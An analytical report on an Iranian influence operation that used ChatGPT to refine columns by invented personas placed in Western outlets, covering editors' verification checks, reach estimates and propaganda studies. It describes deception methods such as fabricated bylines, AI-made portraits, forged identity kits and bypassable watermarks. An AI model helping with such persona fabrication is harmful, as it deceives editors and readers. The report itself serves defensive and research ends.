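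OpenAI said more about "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the same report. Its operators ran the Social Research Center through an invented woman called Mia Clark and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said the evidence suggested links to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, which reporters have described as a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted.

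Anthropic also published Iranian cases in September 2026, and Mina's account suggests the company could say more about some of the people involved. Besides the operator who imitated an activist's Telegram posts, Anthropic described state-aligned organisations that hid where their political material came from, and operators linked to security services who used Claude to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. Unmasking critics is more dangerous than inventing columnists, because the people identified may go to prison. Hiding the source of political material is closer to what the Bogus Bylines operators did, but the method is too common to show a connection. Mina writes that these activities were run by different actors, some of them political enemies of one another, and that there is no evidence they belonged to a single operation.

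## How the articles passed editors and what outlets did afterwards

The editors who published Hoskins and the other personas received competent columns from freelancers they had probably never heard of, and had no access to ChatGPT's or Facebook's records. The columns could reach them in several ways.

### Four routes into print

Iran Journal reports that the operators pitched small and mid-sized outlets directly. Editors normally read a pitched draft, decide whether it suits the outlet, and perhaps check whether a few of its links support the claims. Mina points out that newsrooms put considerable effort into checking facts but also rely on contributors being who they claim to be. They nearly always are, so an editor who checked every contributor would spend many hours confirming the identities of real people.

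Middle East Monitor probably got its articles by direct pitch, though nobody has reported this. According to Сизов, it published four of the personas: Hoskins, Michael Harrison, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson. Because it published several of them, its editors could have compared the writers' emails for shared habits. CounterPunch had a similar clue in the unusual email service that Alice Donovan and Sophie Mangal both used.

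A syndicated article by an invented journalist can be published without anyone at the syndication service or the newspaper having spoken to the supposed writer. Editors at both look at the text, but the service may leave the final judgement to the newspaper, while the newspaper assumes that the service knows its writers.

Daily Kos staff do not review posts in the site's open community section before publication, so the operation did not have to get Hoskins's posts past an editor. NPR notes that the section's rules prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not." The Hoskins persona clearly broke this rule, but staff at such sites usually cannot act on a violation until someone notices it.

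Republication takes the least effort from the operators. A website copies another outlet's article, with or without permission, and usually relies on whatever checks that outlet made. Miller describes the almost 100 articles as "published or republished" but does not separate the two. The Sophia Gonzalez article that appeared in both LA Progressive and CounterPunch might have been republished, or the operators could have pitched it to both.

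### The Port St. Joe Star column

The best-documented article, Hoskins's column on the cost of the Iran war, reached newspapers through PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that syndicates commentary. One of the recipients was the Port St. Joe Star, a tiny weekly in Gulf County, Florida (population about 15,000).

The Star's publisher, David Adlerstein, explained his decision in an email to *The Washington Post*, whose report Сизов translated. PeaceVoice had been sending him material for years, but he usually didn't print it because his part of Florida is very Republican. He found this column thought-provoking, and it was not a harsh attack on President Trump, which many of his readers would have disliked. Because he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice, he felt no need to check where the column came from or who had written it.

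The Star published the article on 22 September 2026 under the headline "The cost of American power in the Iran war", with the portrait that OpenAI's checking tool later identified as AI-made. OpenAI published its report about two weeks later. It also contacted Tom Hastings, PeaceVoice's founding director. According to Mina, PeaceVoice said it had been unaware of the deception.

It is unclear when OpenAI contacted Hastings. If it was before 22 September, PeaceVoice might have been able to warn the newspapers in time. October is more likely, since OpenAI was still finding articles that month and Adlerstein's email mentions no warning.

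Adlerstein was stricter than many editors would be. He rejected most of what PeaceVoice sent, presumably including many columns by real people. But he was judging the text, and the text was suitable. He also had good reason to trust PeaceVoice, which was what it appeared to be. His mistake was to extend that trust to a writer whom nobody at PeaceVoice may ever have spoken to.

His email is also the best direct evidence of why a restrained tone helped the operators. PeaceVoice would have rejected a furious column about Trump, as it does most submissions. The operators needed to satisfy PeaceVoice and may never have heard of Port St. Joe, so their restraint doesn't mean that they were aiming at Republican counties.

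### What PeaceVoice and the outlets did after 8 October

The Hoskins column got through even though PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI-generated submissions. Hastings told the *Post* that PeaceVoice made the policy stricter after OpenAI contacted him. People who invent an author will also lie about using a chatbot, so a stricter ban will stop them only if PeaceVoice can enforce it.

The ban also deals with the less important part of the deception, because readers would still have believed that an American peace activist was addressing them if the operators had written the whole column by hand. A real activist who isn't confident in English and mentions using ChatGPT to correct the grammar could lose a place in the newspaper. A rule that someone at PeaceVoice must talk to each new writer would have been more useful. PeaceVoice may have introduced one, but the press accounts mention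 only the rules on AI.

Reports differ on how Daily Kos responded. On 8 October NPR reported that Hoskins's posts were still up, and that Daily Kos had said its community section is separate from its staff's reporting. In the *Post*'s report, which Сизов translated on 12 October, Daily Kos said it had removed the articles and was reviewing its procedures. The simplest explanation is that Daily Kos removed them between the two reports.

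Markos Moulitsas, who founded Daily Kos, told the *Post* that campaigns like this one do enormous damage to the site. He wrote that members already accused one another of being bots or fake accounts merely because they disagreed, and that the operation made this worse. Such damage doesn't require a large audience, because a member who never read Hoskins can still cite the case when calling an opponent of the war a fake. Some of the harm therefore came from exposing the operation, although keeping it secret would hardly have been better.

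Middle East Monitor did not reply to NPR, but it gave the *Post* much the same statement as Daily Kos did, saying that it had removed the articles and was reviewing its procedures. By 8 October it had taken down the personas' author pages. Neither NPR nor Сизов reports that the site explained how four invented writers got at least 21 articles published there.

Removing the articles stops them from misleading new readers, but it doesn't help people who read "Trump's Hormuz illusion" in April and may still remember it as an American's opinion. It also makes the texts harder to study, because someone who wants to know, for instance, whether the personas ever criticised Iran's government now has to look for archived copies. An outlet could address both problems by leaving the page in place with a note that the author did not exist, and perhaps a link to a copy of the text, though this would keep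 the operators' work in circulation.

Adlerstein gave the fullest public explanation of any editor involved, and his newsroom was probably the smallest. Сизов does not report whether the Star removed the column or printed a correction.

Another outlet came to light in late November, when Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported on the operation. According to Miller, the persona who wrote about Australia was Alice Johnson, not the supposed New Zealander Noah Lamington. One of Johnson's articles, published in Middle East Monitor in March, said that Australia did not plan to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz and took this as a sign that the United States and its allies were divided. The other, published about a month later in Geopolitical Monitor, presented a cut in Australian fuel taxes as evidence that Western countries were having to absorb the war's economic costs.

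Reporters have named twelve outlets, including Geopolitical Monitor. The Star, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor answered the *Post*. Neither NPR nor Сизов quotes a statement from any of the other nine. Mina writes that some publications removed material or reviewed their procedures, but this may refer only to Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

CounterPunch is the most surprising of the nine outlets. After the Donovan case, it published a long, self-critical investigation of how a persona had fooled it, yet nine years later it ran an article by Gonzalez. It may have made some checks that Gonzalez passed, but a site that receives dozens of pitches a day can easily lack the time to apply what it has learned.

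### Which checks would have exposed Hoskins

Hoskins claimed to be an American writing under his own name, which gives an editor something definite to test.

| Check | Would it have exposed Hoskins? | Cost to a small newsroom | Cost to a writer who needs a pseudonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform location label | Probably | A minute | Low, unless the country itself is a secret |
| Image provenance tool | It would have raised suspicion at the Star | A minute | Low, if the writer can explain a generated portrait |
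| Reverse image search | No | A minute | Low |
| AI-text detector | No | Little money, but many false alarms | Moderate, if the writer uses AI to disguise a familiar style |
| Video call | Probably | Ten or twenty minutes for each new writer | Moderate, because the editor sees a face |
| Proof of identity | Perhaps | Time, and a safe place to keep documents | High, if the documents leak |
| Payment details | Only if Hoskins had wanted to be paid | A fee and some paperwork | High, because banks and tax offices keep records |

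Location labels are the most useful check for the effort involved. X began showing the country an account operates from in November 2025, and Meta's networks give location information for some accounts. Anyone can see that Hoskins's accounts are labelled as being in Iran, which doesn't fit the biography of an American freelancer. An American could be travelling, but an editor could ask about it.

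A location label that matches the biography is much weaker evidence, because a VPN can produce one. Nobody has reported a revealing label on the accounts of the other six personas. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, a month before the Florida column appeared, so an editor who looked in September would have had to find the location on one of the other accounts, if they were still online.

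Checks on the portrait give very different results depending on the tool. OpenAI's provenance tool gives a result for the picture in the Star that would justify a phone call, but not rejecting a column. The tool would not have helped anyone looking at Middle East Monitor's author page for Hoskins, which in June had a placeholder image instead of a portrait.

A reverse image search would have found Hoskins's own profiles or nothing, and either result might have reassured an editor. The provenance tool could also fail next time. Williams, an expert, told Dark Reading in 2024 that even digital watermarks, the hidden marks that some AI companies put in their output, are easy to bypass.

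AI-text detectors are a poor way to check a writer's identity. Another expert quoted in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* said that they flagged too much human writing. He didn't expect this to improve, because developers can use any reliable detector to train a more convincing generator. Some commercial detectors have since become much better at recognising human writing, so his prediction looks too pessimistic. But even a small error rate is a problem for a busy editor. CounterPunch's editor received about 75 pitches a day in 2017, or about 2,250 a month. If humans had written all of them, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human writing would have flagged about 45 pitches a month.

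A perfect detector could show that ChatGPT had revised Hoskins's column, but not whether Hoskins existed. It would also flag a column by a retired teacher in Ohio who had asked ChatGPT to shorten it, so the editor would have to reject both writers or find another way to check which of them existed.

A video call tests the person directly, so the operators would have needed someone who spoke fluent English, could pass for an American, and knew the column well enough to discuss it. They relied on ChatGPT for their English, so they may not have had such a person. They could have refused the call, as Donovan refused to talk "for security reasons", but that excuse would have been strange from a freelancer who published political opinions under his own name and photograph.

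Face-swapping software makes such a video call less reliable than it used to be. Criminals already imitate people's colleagues on video to request urgent transfers of money. Deceiving an editor is easier, because the editor has never seen the freelancer and the face needs to match only one portrait. But the caller would still have to give a convincing account of where Hoskins lived or which local newspaper he read. The trick would also have been harder to repeat at Middle East Monitor, where the operators would have needed four different people, or one person who could convincingly play all four.

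**Proof of identity** may be a weaker check than a call in a small newsroom, although it sounds stricter. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes ProKYC, a kit that Nigerian fraud rings used to forge pictures of a person holding an identity document. The kit also adds false location data, so that a picture taken in Nigeria appears to come from Sydney. The forgeries were meant to fool banks, which spend far more on detecting them than a Florida weekly can. Asking for identification could still have worked if the operators had preferred to give up on the outlet, as Donovan's operators did when CounterPunch asked for it.

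Payment details let an editor rely on a bank's identity checks. American sanctions make it hard to pay someone in Iran, and an American publication will usually ask a paid freelancer for a tax form. To be paid, Hoskins would therefore have needed a real person's bank account and tax number. But a persona can decline the money, and editors with small budgets are unlikely to insist. Many real activists write for free, so declining a fee isn't suspicious in itself.

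In the Florida case, Adlerstein could have done something even easier and asked PeaceVoice whether anyone there had ever spoken to Hoskins. PeaceVoice was also best placed to make a video call, because one fifteen-minute call could have protected every newspaper it supplies, while the same call by an editor at one of those newspapers would protect only that newspaper's readers.

### Writers who need a false name

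Some honest writers can't safely use their own names. An Iranian who criticises the government and has family in Tehran may need a pseudonym, and a rule that every author must prove a legal name would silence that person along with Hoskins. Handing over a passport is also riskier than it may seem to an editor in Florida, because security-linked operators like those Anthropic described would not find it hard to break into a small newspaper's email account.

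Editors can reduce this conflict by checking writers who ask for a pseudonym differently from those who don't. Hoskins did not ask for secrecy. He presented himself as an ordinary American with a public profile, who would lose very little by taking a call. A writer who does ask for a pseudonym could talk to the editor without being recorded, or a journalist or human rights organisation that the editor already trusts could confirm who the writer is. The editor wouldn't need to keep any documents. The outlet could then tell readers that the name is false and say as much about the writer's position as is safe, as CounterPunch did with "Werther".

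The operators could exploit this by claiming that their next persona is in danger. When a writer asks for secrecy, an editor should therefore find someone who can vouch for them rather than skip the check. This can take a small newspaper days, and some will decide that an unsolicited column isn't worth the effort. Real dissidents would then lose a place to publish.

None of these checks would stop operators who hired a real American to sign the columns, much as Peace Data hired real freelancers. But hiring someone would cost more than inventing Hoskins did, and the accomplice could later talk to a reporter.

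## How far the articles reached and what AI added

OpenAI rated the operation's articles and comments separately on the Breakout Scale, which measures spread, not severity, so a fairly harmless rumour could reach Category Four. Iran Journal and Bot Mutiny both report that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. Some reporters gave only the higher rating. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, gives the whole Iranian campaign a 4, under a subheading that treats the scale as a measure of severity.

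### Why the ratings differ

The comments' rating makes sense because hardly anyone outside the operation reacted to them. OpenAI presumably found them in more than one place, since comments confined to one network and one group of readers would belong in Category One.

According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI put the operation in Category Four because the operators had placed content in mainstream outlets. Nimmo writes in *The Breakout Scale* that Category Four operations "break out from social media completely" and that mainstream media amplify them. One accepted column can be enough for this rating, however few people read it.

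The gap between the two ratings may therefore be bigger than the gap in audience. A comment rises through the categories only if strangers share it. By the time an article appears, an editor has already chosen to share it, so an operation that pitches to editors can skip the first three categories.

Under these categories, a column in a tiny Florida weekly could rank above a hoax that far more people saw. In an older case, OpenAI investigated a hoax in which an X account pretended to be a Russian troll using OpenAI's models. The original tweet got five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but tweets about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists started asking questions. OpenAI put the hoax at the upper end of Category Three.

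Johnson writes that ratings of 4 and 5 indicate campaigns that reached mainstream audiences and prompted fact-checks and official denials. That describes the Russian operation well, since it spread a fake recording about the water supply in La Paz that the Bolivian government had to deny. But Johnson gives no example of a government or fact-checker responding to a Bogus Bylines article before OpenAI's report, and it is hard to see what they would have responded to, because claims such as petrol being expensive don't call for an official denial.

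### Whether the outlets were mainstream media

Most of the publications were small, but the scale sets no minimum size. The more useful questions are whether an editor chose the article and whether it reached people who would not have seen the operators' own accounts.

The Daily Kos posts don't meet the first part of this test because no editor chose them. If the operators had published only on Daily Kos, Category Four would have been the wrong rating, even though the site has far more readers than most of the other outlets.

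Middle East Monitor is harder to place on the scale. It is an edited publication with a large following, but according to Сизов it presents itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, so many of its readers probably needed no persuading about the war. A partisan Facebook page stays in Category One, and by the same reasoning having an editor shouldn't make a partisan website count for much more, but the scale has no rule for this.

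The specialist sites, such as Eurasia Review and International Policy Digest, have readers who follow foreign policy closely. They are media by any normal definition, but whether they are mainstream depends largely on how "mainstream" is defined.

The Port St. Joe Star is the best candidate for Category Four. It is a traditional newspaper whose publisher picked the column himself, and many of its readers support the president who was fighting the war, so the column got beyond a like-minded community. But the paper is tiny and may have had the smallest audience of all the outlets.

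Anyone who considers none of these outlets mainstream would probably have to put the articles in Category Three, one step below Category Four, since they appeared on several platforms and in front of several communities. Category Four is defensible, but only at the bottom of the category, well below the *Los Angeles Times* article that Nimmo uses as an example. OpenAI has described other operations as at the low or upper end of a category, but press accounts of this case include no such qualification.

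### Two million followers and far fewer readers

OpenAI published audience figures for one outlet that ran some of the articles. The Jerusalem Post reports that in August 2026 the outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram.

OpenAI did not name the outlet. Сизов writes that Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor have more than three million Facebook followers between them, so the outlet with nearly two million could well be one of them. The three figures add up to about 2.9 million, but that total would count many people two or three times, because a reader may follow the same publication on several networks.

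These followers matter only because, as Mina reports, some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. Without that promotion, the outlet's two million followers might never have come across Hoskins. Nobody has reported how many articles the outlets promoted.

Even a promoted article reaches only a small part of an outlet's following. Facebook doesn't show every post to everyone who follows a page, some followers no longer use their accounts, and most people who see a link scroll past it. The percentages in this example are invented, but they show how quickly the numbers can shrink:

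| Illustrative example | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the outlet | | 2,000,000 |
| See the post about the article | 2% of followers | 40,000 |
| Open the article | 1% of those who see the post | 400 |
| Read it to the end | Half of those who open it | 200 |

In this example, the outlet has 10,000 followers for every person who finishes the article. More generous assumptions narrow the gap, but follower count is still a poor measure of readership. If 10% of followers saw the post and 3% of those opened the article, 6,000 people would open it and 3,000 would finish it.

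The example leaves out readers who came from the outlet's homepage, a newsletter or a search engine, and people who don't follow the page but see the post because a friend shared it. Follower counts can also overstate or understate how many people see a post. OpenAI found that a Russian operation it named "Stop News" had a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers, while the channel's videos each got between 87 and 63,300 views.

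The 40,000 people in the example who saw the post may not have opened the article, but its title, "Trump's Hormuz illusion: Why American oil will not protect US households", contains most of the argument. A Facebook link usually shows the publication's name more prominently than the author's, if it shows the author at all. Someone who read only the title would therefore have seen the claim under Middle East Monitor's name, and the invented American author would have made no difference.

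Press accounts of the case give no page views for any of the articles. The outlets could easily supply them, since websites routinely record how often people open each page.

The accounts give slightly more information about engagement, but they disagree about what drew few reactions. Johnson writes that the stories often failed to attract many comments or social media reactions. Antoniuk and Iran Journal say this about the operators' comments, not the articles. Johnson may have confused the two, or both may be true, since small opinion sites get few reactions to most of what they publish. Few reactions wouldn't prove that an article had few readers, because people rarely respond to a column after reading it.

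The articles still very likely reached more people than Iran's earlier attempts with ChatGPT. In the Iranian case that OpenAI assessed in January 2025, one X account had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. Even the 400 people who open the article in the first example outnumber those followers.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, with those that got content into real media tending to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it would be partly circular if OpenAI judged reach by the Breakout Scale, because the scale automatically ranks content carried by mainstream media above content that stays on social networks. Audience numbers would be better evidence than the scale's categories.

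### Two views of what ChatGPT contributed

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians time but also helped them produce English that read as authentic and that legitimate outlets would publish. He thought an Iranian operation like this one would have struggled much more to do so a few years ago.

OpenAI wrote that the Iranian and Russian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier.

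OpenAI and Linvill can both be right, because OpenAI was describing the method and Linvill was describing who can use it. OpenAI also agreed with part of Linvill's point. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said AI gives such operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability.

The history supports OpenAI's view of the method, since the invented Middle East commentators of 2020 got into dozens of publications without ChatGPT. Bogus Bylines also looks old-fashioned next to the dangers researchers now worry about. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) is about large groups of AI-controlled personas that coordinate with one another, while the Iranian operation had only seven personas, run by people.

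Linvill's claim about language is harder to test. Alice Donovan got published despite faulty English, so small political sites did not require perfect English. But The Diplomat dropped Heshmat Alavi over quality, and better English probably gets more pitches accepted.

An earlier case also seems to involve Iran. In May 2019 the security company FireEye described a network of invented people, some posing as Americans, in *Network of Social Media Accounts Impersonates U.S. Political Candidates*. They had got letters and guest columns supporting Iranian interests into American and Israeli media. FireEye was unsure who ran the network, but Facebook traced related accounts to Iran. The network had only a few successes, not almost 100, and a letter to the editor is much shorter than a column, so this doesn't refute Linvill. It does show that someone working for Iranian interests could probably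 get past Western editors without a chatbot.

How much ChatGPT added depends on who the operators were. Iran's government has run an English-language television channel, Press TV, since 2007, and could presumably have found people there to correct a column, so for a government office ChatGPT would have been mostly a convenience. A small company working for a client would have had to hire someone. If OpenAI's impression of a commercial operation is right, ChatGPT may have saved the operators an editor's salary, which makes Linvill's argument more convincing.

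Earlier Iranian operations allow another comparison. They also used ChatGPT, so they had much the same help with English.

| Operation | Where its content appeared | Signs of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Union of Virtual Media, May 2024 | Mainly its own website | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three social networks | Two at most |
| Storm-2035, August 2024 | Its own websites and social media accounts | Few or no reactions, and no sign of people sharing the articles | Low end of Two |
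| Operation with the al-Sarira account, January 2025 | Social media and web articles | 157 followers on X | Low end of Two |
| Storm-2035 after its return, June 2025 | X | 150 to 350 views for a typical post, and no likes | One |
| Bogus Bylines comments, October 2026 | Social media | A few likes, many from its own accounts | Two |
| Bogus Bylines articles, October 2026 | Other people's publications | Nearly two million Facebook followers for one outlet | Four |

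The International Union of Virtual Media is especially similar to Bogus Bylines because it also used the models for long articles, which OpenAI describes as praising Iran and its allies. Fluent English was clearly not enough for it or for Storm-2035, whose articles OpenAI did not find anyone sharing. Bogus Bylines did better because it took its articles to publications that already had readers, and probably also because it chose arguments that Western editors could accept.

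This fits Nimmo's 2024 comment to Michigan Public that AI doesn't solve the problem of distribution. But ChatGPT also helped fit drafts to outlets' guidelines and write to their editors, which are part of distribution. That help is arguably more interesting than the grammar corrections, since a translator could have fixed the English without knowing what an American opinion editor expects.

An operator could also have read the guidelines and written the email by hand in an hour or so. How much ChatGPT mattered therefore depends on how many pitches the operators sent, which is unknown. At 20 pitches a month, ChatGPT would have saved them a few days of work each month, while at 1,000 they could hardly have managed without it or a larger staff.

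The Category Four rating doesn't show what AI added, because Donovan's articles would have passed the same test and nobody needed a chatbot to write them. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes also assessing "uplift", the extra capability that operators get from AI. To estimate it, an investigator could compare how often editors accepted pitches the operators wrote with ChatGPT and without it. Editors still have some of those emails, and OpenAI's records could show which ones were written with its model.

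### Experiments on AI-assisted propaganda

Researchers have tested whether AI-written propaganda persuades people, though not with these articles. In the best-known experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. GPT-3 is much weaker than the models available to the Bogus Bylines operators.

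The researchers asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the propaganda's main claims. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the subject, 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who had read a GPT-3 version. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the 23-point increase from the originals. When a person improved the instructions or removed the weaker GPT-3 articles, the GPT-3 versions were about as persuasive as the originals.

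The Iranian operators also combined human and AI work, so those last results are the most relevant to them. But GPT-3's articles were not clearly better than what human propagandists had written. The experiment suggests that AI can make persuasive propaganda cheaper to produce. It gives little reason to think that ChatGPT's revisions helped Hoskins's columns persuade more people, although a newer model might do better than GPT-3.

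The increases would probably be much smaller for real readers of Bogus Bylines. One claim in the experiment was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. Few people have a firm opinion about that, whereas most Americans had heard a great deal about the war with Iran. The participants also had to read an article and answered soon afterwards, while someone who reads a column on a website may forget it within days.

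If 200 people finished an article, as in the earlier example, and agreement rose by 19 to 23 points, as in the experiment, about 38 to 46 of them would newly agree with its main claim. That estimate is almost certainly too high for Middle East Monitor, because a large share of its readers would have agreed from the start. It could be closer for a newspaper in a Republican county, but those readers may have been harder to convince.

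In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), including Linvill, studied a real propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. The site, DCWeekly, looked like an American news outlet and had mostly copied its articles from elsewhere. In September 2023 its operators started using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' articles.

The site more than doubled its daily output and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

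A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the site receiving more money or staff in the same month. The site also had no outside editor, so its operators could publish everything that GPT-3 produced. The Iranian operators couldn't publish more articles just by drafting more, because editors decided how many to run. ChatGPT's speed was more useful to them in the comment campaign, which reached almost nobody.

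DCWeekly is also a poor test of Linvill's point about language. The site copied articles from English-language outlets before it used AI, so its English was presumably already good. A team that started with awkward drafts by Persian speakers had more room to improve.

Three days before OpenAI published its report, DiResta (2026) described the wider evidence similarly in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*: generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether they change public opinion is still an open question. One of DiResta's examples is a former editor-in-chief at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to mass-produce articles. A professional editor could write articles without AI, so the gain was presumably speed.

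The experiments by Goldstein and Wack and their colleagues compared texts, so they did not measure the effect of a false author, which was the main deception in Bogus Bylines. To measure it, researchers could give the same Hoskins column to three groups, one with the false biography, one with no author, and one with a note that people in Iran had prepared it. If all three groups found it equally convincing, the operators had put a lot of effort into inventing seven journalists without making the articles more convincing to readers, though they would still have needed the journalists to get the articles past editors.
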